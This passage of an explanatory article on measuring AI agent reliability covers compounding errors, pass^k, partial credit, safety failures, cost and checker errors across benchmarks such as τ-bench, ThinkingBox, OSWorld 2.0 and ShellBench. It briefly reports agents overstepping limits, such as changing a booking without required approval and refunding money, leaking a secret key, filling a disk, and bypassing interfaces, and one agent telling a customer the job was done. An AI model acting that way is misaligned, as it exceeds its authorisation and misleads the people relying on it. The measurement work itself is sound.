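For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for essentially the whole effect, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. They also made the model write 1.42 times as much, so the cause could be either searching a longer list or reasoning for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists account for about half of the effect. Some of that model's long attempts gave no readable answer, but counting them all as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

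Because every step has a known answer, the experiment also shows where the long attempts went wrong. If the second half of a task were no harder than the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was 49.5 percentage points below that square, averaged over tasks. So failures came faster in the second half on at least some of the tasks.

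When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary short task. The later steps therefore weren't hard in themselves. In real work, somebody would have to check the intermediate result before restarting from it.

The experiment also shows that final results can exaggerate how steeply the hazard rises. At one sampling setting, the repeated-attempt method gave a shape of 5.2 when it used only the final results of tasks of different lengths, and 3.6 when it used checkpoints within the same attempts. The hazard was rising in both cases.

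These tests are narrow because they used two small models, which wrote all their answers in a single response without tools or feedback. It is still unknown whether the first hour of a four-hour software task is harder than a one-hour task, though the longer task often comes with more files and longer instructions.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors can build up when early mistakes cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to many five-letter words. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

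Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its attempts by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so one wrong total didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Mittal's step accuracies, by contrast, could fall simply because an early error carried forward.

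The decline might come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text.

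Larger models coped better with long conversations but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning mostly removed self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also let models do far more in one response. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six without writing out its working.

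Current leading models reason before they answer, so this form of self-conditioning may affect them less. But the task had no environment in which a mistake could do lasting damage. When an agent writes a wrong value to a database, the error remains in the database as well as in the agent's history.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong value partway through a planning task and a second model (GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5) took over. They measured the share of the next few values that the second model got right. When they rewrote the history so that the first agent seemed to have saved the correct value, that share fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a note with the correction, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with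 no useful content. Hiding a mistake may prevent self-conditioning, but it also hides that the saved value still needs fixing.

Evidence from ordinary agent attempts is harder to interpret. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,518 attempts at software, command-line and science tasks in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. On the software and command-line tasks, where every step had a label, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

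The 30.5% figure shows that a single mistake often isn't fatal, contrary to the simplest compounding formula. The mixture problem also applies to the 11-to-14-fold increase. If some tasks are much harder than others, wrong steps will tend to follow wrong steps even when no mistake causes another, so the increase alone doesn't show that mistakes cause more mistakes. Still, the ratio is so large that task differences probably don't explain all of it, and an agent clearly can build on a wrong edit. To measure how much one mistake raises the chance of another, researchers have to change the mistake and hold the task fixed, as Sinha's and Pakhomov's teams did.

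Sinha and colleagues also checked annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household-task simulation ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. An agent may repeat a mistake simply because it still doesn't know the right answer, so these figures are better read as upper estimates.

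### Forecasts and remedies

A curve of pass@1 by length can still support forecasts. If an agent passes 47% of 100-minute tasks, people can expect it to pass about 47% of new 100-minute tasks from the same mix, whatever causes the failures.

The right remedy depends on why the agent fails more often on longer tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent's owner would gain most by learning to recognize the hard ones and giving them to someone else. Clearing the agent's history halfway through would not help, because its hazard stays the same throughout each task. In Zhao's experiment, however, restarting Qwen3-8B from a correct intermediate result returned its failure rate to that of a short task. Both agents could have the same pass@1 at every task length, so pass@1 alone is not enough to choose between these remedies.

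To tell such cases apart, testers need to record more than final results:

| What testers record | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| One result per task | How success changes with task length |
| Several results per task | How much tasks of the same length differ |
| Whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed checkpoint | Whether failures come faster before or after it |
| The same checkpoint in a short and a long version of a task | Whether a longer task makes the early steps harder |

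Zhao argues that benchmarks which already repeat attempts could add checkpoints with little extra work. That is true of arithmetic, where every correct attempt produces the same 24th value. But two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways, and halfway through, neither may have anything that a test could mark as right or wrong.

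## Does a high pass@1 mean that an agent succeeds every time?

A high pass@1 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds every time. The agent may fail the same few tasks on every attempt, or it may fail any task occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two cases with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task pass, averaged over tasks. The previous section used pass^2 to study how failures develop within a task, but the measure comes from tests of customer service agents.

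### Why customer service needs another measure

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a document of company rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. It then talks to a customer simulated by a second language model.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The rules allow only one return or exchange per order. The customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes only if its messages contain both amounts and the final database shows the return and no other change.

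Yao and colleagues argue that pass@k suits programming, where developers can use unit tests to find a correct program among many. A company that serves customers with an agent needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly each time, however the customer words it, because the company can't hold eight conversations with a customer and keep the best one.

If c of n attempts at a task pass, the estimate is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only passes:

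estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator.

For example, if 8 of 10 attempts pass and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22.2%. The plug-in formula (c/n)^k gives 32.8%. This formula overestimates pass^k on average because the curve x^k bends upward, whereas the plug-in formula for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average. If an agent passes 80% of the time, plug-in estimates of pass^5 from ten attempts average 40.6%, while the true value is 32.8%.

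### What pass@1 reveals about pass^k

Agents A and B from the first section have the same pass@1, but their pass^5 scores are very different. Agent A has a 0.6 chance of solving each task, so it solves a given task five times in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Agent B gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^5 score is still 60%.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
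| Agent A | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These two agents are the extreme cases for a pass@1 of 60%. Pass^k can't be higher than pass@1, since k passes in a row include a first pass. It also can't be lower than the kth power of pass@1, by Jensen's inequality. For k above 1, it equals that power only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

For a given pass@1, differences in success probability between tasks raise the average chance of passing two attempts out of two. Suppose an agent solves one task with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, so its pass@1 is 60%. It passes both attempts 81% of the time on the first task and 9% on the second, an average of 45%. If it solved each task with probability 0.6, the average would be 36%. The difference of 9 percentage points, or 0.09, equals the variance of the two probabilities.

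The possible range is wide unless pass@1 is very high:

| pass@1 | Possible pass^5 | Possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% to 60% | 0.004% to 60% |
| 90% | 59.0% to 90% | 12.2% to 90% |
| 95% | 77.4% to 95% | 35.8% to 95% |
| 99% | 95.1% to 99% | 81.8% to 99% |

### Results on τ-bench

In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Some later papers misprint the second figure as pass@8, but pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1.

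Much of the fall from 61% to 25% comes from erratic behavior. But if GPT-4o had found all the tasks equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Current models do much better on tasks of this kind. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark and its successors, reports that the open model GLM-5.2 averaged 81.6% in retail, 89.3% in airline and 98.2% in telecom over three trials. With a pass@1 of 98.2%, pass^8 would be at least 86%, however much success rates varied between tasks.

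Two methods can also rank differently on the two measures. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) compared ordinary function calling, in which the model calls tools through its built-in format, with IRMA, which reformulates the agent's input. Each method made five attempts at the retail tasks.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 60.5% | 45.2% | 26.1% |
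| IRMA | 58.3% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

Function calling leads in pass^1 by about one standard error, so the two methods may be equally good on a single attempt. IRMA solved 43 of the 115 tasks on all five attempts, while function calling solved 30, a difference that is harder to explain by chance. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed tasks with wrong answer keys or faulty customer instructions.

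### Thinkingbox: 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks

The most detailed data on repeated attempts come from Thinkingbox-bench, which Li and colleagues describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They released it in August 2026 and revised the paper in November. Its 507 workflows cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The companies and records are fictional, but the researchers modeled the workflows on private business cases.

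Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an example task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. The agent has to get the booking reference from the guest, add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the right code.

The checker compares the final database with a single correct version. An attempt fails if a value is wrong, a record is missing or the agent made an extra change. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks one required point in the agent's final message, such as a warning that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

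Each model made 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 in all. The simulated customer's opening message was always the same, but its later replies could vary in wording. The results therefore reflect some variation in the customer as well as in the agent.

The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column is the share of tasks that each model passed on all 20 attempts, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20 when n is also 20.

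| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Unbiased pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues published the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for every task with fewer than 20 passes, so it barely distinguishes weak models from one another. But with 20 attempts, the plug-in estimate has a large upward bias. If an agent passes a task 95% of the time, its true pass^20 is 35.8%, while plug-in estimates from 20 attempts average 51.9%.

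The choice of formula changed GPT-5.4's published score. Microsoft first reported its pass^20 as 25.25%, then as 30.62% in the revised paper, although the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts was 128 in both cases. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 is the share of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts, so the paper's column seems to mix the two formulas. Comparing the models' unbiased figures is fairer.

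### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

Claude Opus 5's pass^20 is 47.5% because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The counts behind the scores show how much the concentration of failures varies between models.

| Model | Tasks always passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks never passed | Share of failed attempts that were at never-passed tasks |
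|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 415 | 54 | 22% |

Among real models, GPT-6 Astra comes about as close as any to agent B, and Kimi-K3 to agent A. Their pass@1 scores are within 1 point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt and nearly five times as many that it never passed.

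Flawed tasks could cause repeated failures, since an agent can't pass a task with a wrong answer key. But they don't explain most of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 75 of those 106.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts into four types:

| Type of failure | Average over 14 models | Claude Opus 5 |
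|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| The agent changed the records, but incorrectly | 10.3% | 2.0% |
| The agent left the customer's request incomplete or gave a contradictory answer | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| The agent never made a required change | 2.9% | 0.8% |

In an example of the first type, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it, and the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The company's rules required a new access request, which would have avoided the error.

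The researchers probably overcounted the failures caused by tool errors, because they assigned types in a fixed order, starting with tool errors. An attempt with both an unrecovered tool error and an unrelated wrong change therefore counts only as a tool error.

One analysis covered 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

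*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026) describes a task in which a traveler asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. The switch requires a manager's approval, but Qwen3.8-27B made it without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveler the job was done.

The researchers then trained the model further on tasks outside the benchmark, rewarding it only when an attempt passed every check. Afterward, the model left that booking alone in all 20 attempts. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it passed every time nearly tripled, from 38 to 107.

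### Twelve measures of reliability

Reliability involves more than passing every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of it in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
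| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

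The study tested 15 models released over about two years on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model made five attempts per task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The robustness tests made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed fields, changed date formats, and gave the agent five rewordings of each task.

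Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording a task still lowered some agents' accuracy considerably.

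It is hard to judge how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two are scored on different scales. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Robustness is already at least 0.92 for 12 of the 15 agents, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. The individual measures are more informative. For example, agents have become better at stating realistic levels of confidence overall, but on GAIA they haven't become better at telling their successes from their failures.

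Safety is separate from the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### The corrected consistency score

The final version of the paper also corrects the measure of whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. The original formula divided the sample variance of the results by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of the K attempts that passed, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the sample variance is K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five attempts, the ratio was therefore 1.25 whenever the results were mixed, and the formula gave −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that passed four of five attempts scored 0, the same as one that passed three.

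Four readers of the preprint noticed the mistake. The new formula uses the variance of the observed results and divides it by 0.25, the largest value it can have:

consistency = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

Four passes in five attempts now score 0.36, and three passes score 0.04. With the true probabilities, agent A would score 0.04 and agent B would score 1.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, so this measure isn't independent of accuracy, although the researchers intended all twelve measures to be. The tracker's least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes, 0.80. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also have more consistent outcomes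 partly because they fail the same tasks every time.

The score also depends on the number of attempts. An agent that truly passes half the time should score 0, but its score averages 0.2 with five attempts and 0.1 with ten. The Princeton researchers chose this version because it describes the observed attempts rather than estimating the underlying probability. Comparisons are fair only if every agent makes the same number of attempts.

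### Objections to pass^k

Pass^k depends on k, and there is no natural value for it. Yao and colleagues reported values up to 8, and Li and colleagues chose 20. The choice can decide which agent ranks first. Compare agent B with an agent C that has a 90% chance of solving every task:

| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass^5 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent C | 90% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 12.2% |

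Agent C leads up to k = 4 and trails from k = 5 onward. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that an agent never fails, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of success on every task would eventually score close to zero. Publishing the whole curve, as Li and colleagues do up to k = 20, avoids an arbitrary choice of k but doesn't produce a single ranking.

A large k also magnifies the effect of faults unrelated to the agent. Li and colleagues count server errors as failed attempts. If such errors spoiled 1% of attempts at random, a perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% but a pass^20 of 82%. Mistakes by the simulated customer could have a similar effect. Two language models checked 19,390 of the customer's replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they examined.

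Another objection is that few people give an agent the same task 20 times. If someone gives it 20 different tasks, picked at random from a large collection, the chance that it succeeds at all of them is (pass@1)²⁰. For Claude Opus 5 on work like Thinkingbox's, that chance is 0.03%, and the expected number of successes is about 13. Its pass^20 of 47.5% is the chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row at one randomly chosen task. For varied work, the expected number of successes and the chance of succeeding at every task depend only on pass@1, so agents A and B are equally good.

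Inconsistent answers are a problem, however, for a company that handles the same request from thousands of customers. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, under the same policy. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get different answers, which might damage the airline's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Pass^k measures this consistency much better than pass@1 does, but real customers differ more than τ-bench's simulated ones, who have the same account and goal on every attempt. Rewording the requests, as in the Princeton tests, is closer to real use.

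Critics can also object that pass^k favors an agent that fails the same tasks every time. Among agents with equal pass@1 scores, the one whose failures are concentrated in the fewest tasks has the highest pass^k. Whether that agent is better depends on what its owner can do about the failures, since retrying can help agent A but not agent B.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage, since developers can fix them one by one and keep the agent away from those tasks in the meantime. But developers first have to know which tasks those are, and the agents' own confidence ratings are of limited help. In the Princeton tests, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task. A randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure 54% to 75% of the time, depending on the agent, where guessing would give 50%. A company with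 a fixed list of request types can find the ones its agent fails by testing each repeatedly, but with requests it hasn't seen before, it may not know the agent will fail until it has.

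## What does a pass-or-fail verdict leave out of a long task?

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how far the agent got, what harm it did along the way, how much time and money it spent, and whether the checker was right. These omissions matter little for a function of a few lines, which a programmer can easily discard and regenerate, but much more when an attempt takes hundreds of actions.

### Strict and partial scores for programs

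*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) used both a strict and a partial score on 5,000 programming problems. The strict score, called strict accuracy, is the share of problems for which a program passes every test. The partial score, called the test case average, gives each program credit for the share of tests it passes.

GPT-Neo 2.7B, the best of the four models tested, had a strict accuracy of 1.12% and a test case average of 10.15%. On the hardest problems, all four models had a strict accuracy of zero, but their test case averages ranged from 0.21% to 6.54%.

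When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on the same problems, they used only strict accuracy. They thought Hendrycks's team had reported the partial score only to reduce variance, because the strict scores were so low.

The share of tests a program passes may not reflect how close it is to a solution. Some APPS problems have only two possible answers, "YES" and "NO", so a program that always prints "YES" might pass half the tests without working out any of the answers.

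### Why the gap widens on longer tasks

Longer tasks tend to have more requirements, and a strict verdict demands all of them. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others:

| Requirements | Average share met | Chance of meeting all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 27 | 90% | 5.8% |

The partial score stays the same, while the strict score falls toward zero.

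*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, argues that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse for long computer tasks, since an agent that achieves nothing gets the same zero as one that only misses a final verification step. Its 108 desktop tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from email and bank records, and a new email changes the task while the agent is working.

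The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Its failed attempts therefore received about 43% of the credit on average, far more than those in the study by Khanal and colleagues.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes, though partial scores stayed high. Pass@1 can't rank agents that all score zero, so a partial score is most useful on the longest tasks.

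Agents can also rank differently on the two scores. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% compared with 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% compared with 18.2%). The gap in completions is only five or six tasks, though, so it could be due to chance.

### How benchmarks award partial credit

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company in which agents do 175 office and programming tasks. The developers divided each task into checkpoints and gave each one points according to how important they judged it to be. Someone who hadn't written the task then reviewed the points. The formula reserves half the credit for finishing:

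partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

An agent that passes nine of ten equal checkpoints scores 0.45, and one that passes all ten scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, those two figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on the same attempts.

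*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracks an agent's progress during the attempt. For the task "put a clean egg in microwave", the agent earns a quarter of the credit for each of four steps: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. The "progress rate" is the highest score the agent has reached so far, so an agent that later undoes its own work keeps the credit.

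This method needs a known sequence of steps, so Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems to leave only one possible sequence for each. Software tasks often have many possible solutions, and an agent that takes an unexpected route might earn little credit until it finishes. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids this by checking only the final state, whatever order the agent worked in.

### Objections to partial credit

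Partial scores depend on how the developers weight the parts of a task, and different reasonable choices can reverse a ranking. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines three partial scores for tasks whose checkpoints contain several steps. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with a single step and another with nine. Agent X completes only the single step, and Agent Y completes only eight of the nine. Agent X ranks higher if the score is the share of checkpoints fully completed, but Agent Y ranks higher if it is the share of steps completed.

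| Score | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 0% | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints completed | 50% | 0% |
| Average share of each checkpoint | 50% | 44% |
| Share of all steps | 10% | 80% |

Agent X leads on two of the partial scores, and agent Y leads by 70 points on the other.

A more basic objection to partial scores is that a half-finished job may be worse than no work at all. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database and stops halfway. A partial score might be 50%, but staff now have to search two databases and may not know which copy of a record is current. The company might have been better off if the agent had never started. A scale from 0 to 1 can't represent a result worse than doing nothing. Pass@1 can't either, since it gives zero both to the half-finished migration and to an agent that changed nothing.

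Partial credit makes more sense when people can use the finished parts without the rest. If an agent translates 18 of 20 separate documents correctly, someone only has to redo two. The right way to score a task therefore depends on whether its parts are useful separately, which may vary within one benchmark.

A weighted score can also let an agent make up for a serious violation with routine work. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) gives safety checks the largest weights to prevent this, and *ClawMark* (2026) also gives high weights to its "red lines". But enough routine checks can outweigh any fixed weight. With 20 routine checks worth one point each and a red line worth five, an agent that crosses the line and does everything else still scores 80%. *ClawMark* always reports the strict success rate alongside the weighted score.

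Strict scoring also involves judgments about importance, because someone has to decide what counts as a requirement. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks for personal assistants, one of which asks the agent to choose a restaurant and name the files that settled the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed all nine checks. Of the rest, 518 failed only because they didn't name the right files.

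The request asked for the files, so it is fair to count these as failures. But someone who mainly wanted a place to eat would have been satisfied with far more than 26% of the answers, while an accountant who had to justify a payment might care about the files as much as the answer.

### Harm along the way

An agent can finish its task and still do damage. Koc and colleagues included 381 safety criteria in ShellBench, such as not recommending that someone pay the same invoice twice. Each task starts with a realistic collection of files, some of which are out of date, and some collections include phishing emails.

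ShellBench's first results, announced in November, came from 53,100 attempts by 12 models (Koc, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra led with 62.5%. The models failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of the attempts (EconoTimes, *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*, 2026).

In December, the researchers expanded the study to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra still ranked first with the same score, and 17.1% of attempts had a safety failure.

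| Result in the December study | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36,301 | 42.9% |
| Failed only on correctness | 33,858 | 40.0% |
| Failed only on safety | 4,560 | 5.4% |
| Failed on both | 9,870 | 11.7% |

The other 11 attempts had no clear verdict. A checker that tested only correctness would have passed 48.3% of the attempts, and about one in nine of those passes included a safety failure.

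ShellBench's pass@1 counts an attempt as a failure if it meets every correctness criterion but fails on safety. But the score doesn't show whether an agent's failures were harmless or dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had almost the same pass@1, at 58.8% and 58.7%. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's failed on safety, compared with 13.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

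A failed safety criterion doesn't always mean the agent would have caused harm. In one task, 76% of attempts failed a criterion about a child's school pickup, and an answer could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. A language model graded most of the criteria, and when people reviewed a sample, they agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had found, so the true rate may be lower than 17.1%.

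*OSWorld 2.0* describes more concrete damage. One agent uploaded a software project with a secret access key still in its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. Nobody was attacking the agents in these examples. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, tested agents for data leaks on 12 ordinary tasks because most earlier research had concentrated on deliberate attacks.

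A checker can miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state it examines. For example, Thinkingbox's comparison of databases catches unwanted changes to records, but an agent can read private data it doesn't need without changing any records. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden information from applications in about 14% of tasks, and in about 33% they bypassed the interface a user would see. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but a pass wouldn't show that the agent had taken one.

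Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do harm. If each action independently had a 0.1% chance of causing damage, an attempt with 30 actions would cause damage about 3% of the time. An attempt with 318 actions, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time, would do so about 27% of the time. The real relationship may be different because some tasks have few dangerous actions, and the ShellBench study doesn't compare safety failures by task length.

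### Cost and time

Two agents with similar pass@1 scores may cost very different amounts to run. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at an estimated average cost of $0.19, while GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. Someone who chose by pass@1 alone would pay almost six times as much for about one more success per hundred attempts.

Developers can also sometimes raise pass@1 by spending more on the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 50.5% at its lowest reasoning effort to 66.4% at its highest, but Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 60.4% to 56.3% with more effort. A comparison that ignores cost may therefore favor the developer with the larger budget.

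Failed attempts cost money too. If an agent works through many tasks, the average cost of a completed one is

cost per completed task = average cost per attempt / pass@1

The table applies this to four agents on OSWorld 2.0.

| Model | Average cost per attempt | pass@1 | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
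| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest pass@1, but each task it completed cost nearly twice as much as one completed by Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, each additional completed task cost about $1,600, but that estimate is very rough because the two scores differ by fewer than three tasks.

MiniMax M3 had the lowest cost per completed task, but that doesn't make it the best choice, because it failed more than 95% of its attempts and the formula leaves out the cost of finding those failures and repairing any damage. If a person needed 20 minutes to check each result, checking would take more than seven hours per completed task for MiniMax M3 and about an hour and a half for Claude Opus 4.8.

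A score of zero also doesn't show how quickly the agent failed. *TheAgentCompany* reports that GPT-4o seemed better than a large Llama model at giving up early on tasks beyond its ability, which saved steps and money. GPT-4o's average attempt took 14.6 steps and cost $1.30. An early failure leaves more time to give the job to someone else, which matters more when the attempt could otherwise run for hours.

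Cost and time are easier to report than partial credit because nobody has to judge how important each subtask is. But prices change, and some cost figures are estimates. Koc and colleagues calculated theirs from list prices and assumptions about which text the companies would charge for at a discount. Publishing token counts and running time as well lets readers update the calculation.

### When the checker is wrong

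The verdict itself may be mistaken. A false pass is a wrong result that the checker accepts, and a false failure is a correct result that it rejects. Let p be the true pass@1, f the share of wrong results that pass, and g the share of correct results that fail. The measured score then averages

measured pass@1 = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

With f = 10% and g = 5%:

| True pass@1 | Measured pass@1 |
|---|---|
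| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

The checker's errors raise the scores of weak agents, because most of their results are wrong and the checker accepts some of them. Strong agents score lower than they should because they have more correct results for the checker to reject. The gap between the weakest and strongest agents in the table therefore shrinks from 80 points to 68.

Extra attempts don't remove this bias. If the true pass@1 is 10%, one attempt at each of 100 tasks gives an average score of 18.5%, with a standard deviation of up to 3.9 points. With 100 attempts at each task, the standard deviation falls to at most 0.4 points, but the average is still 18.5%.

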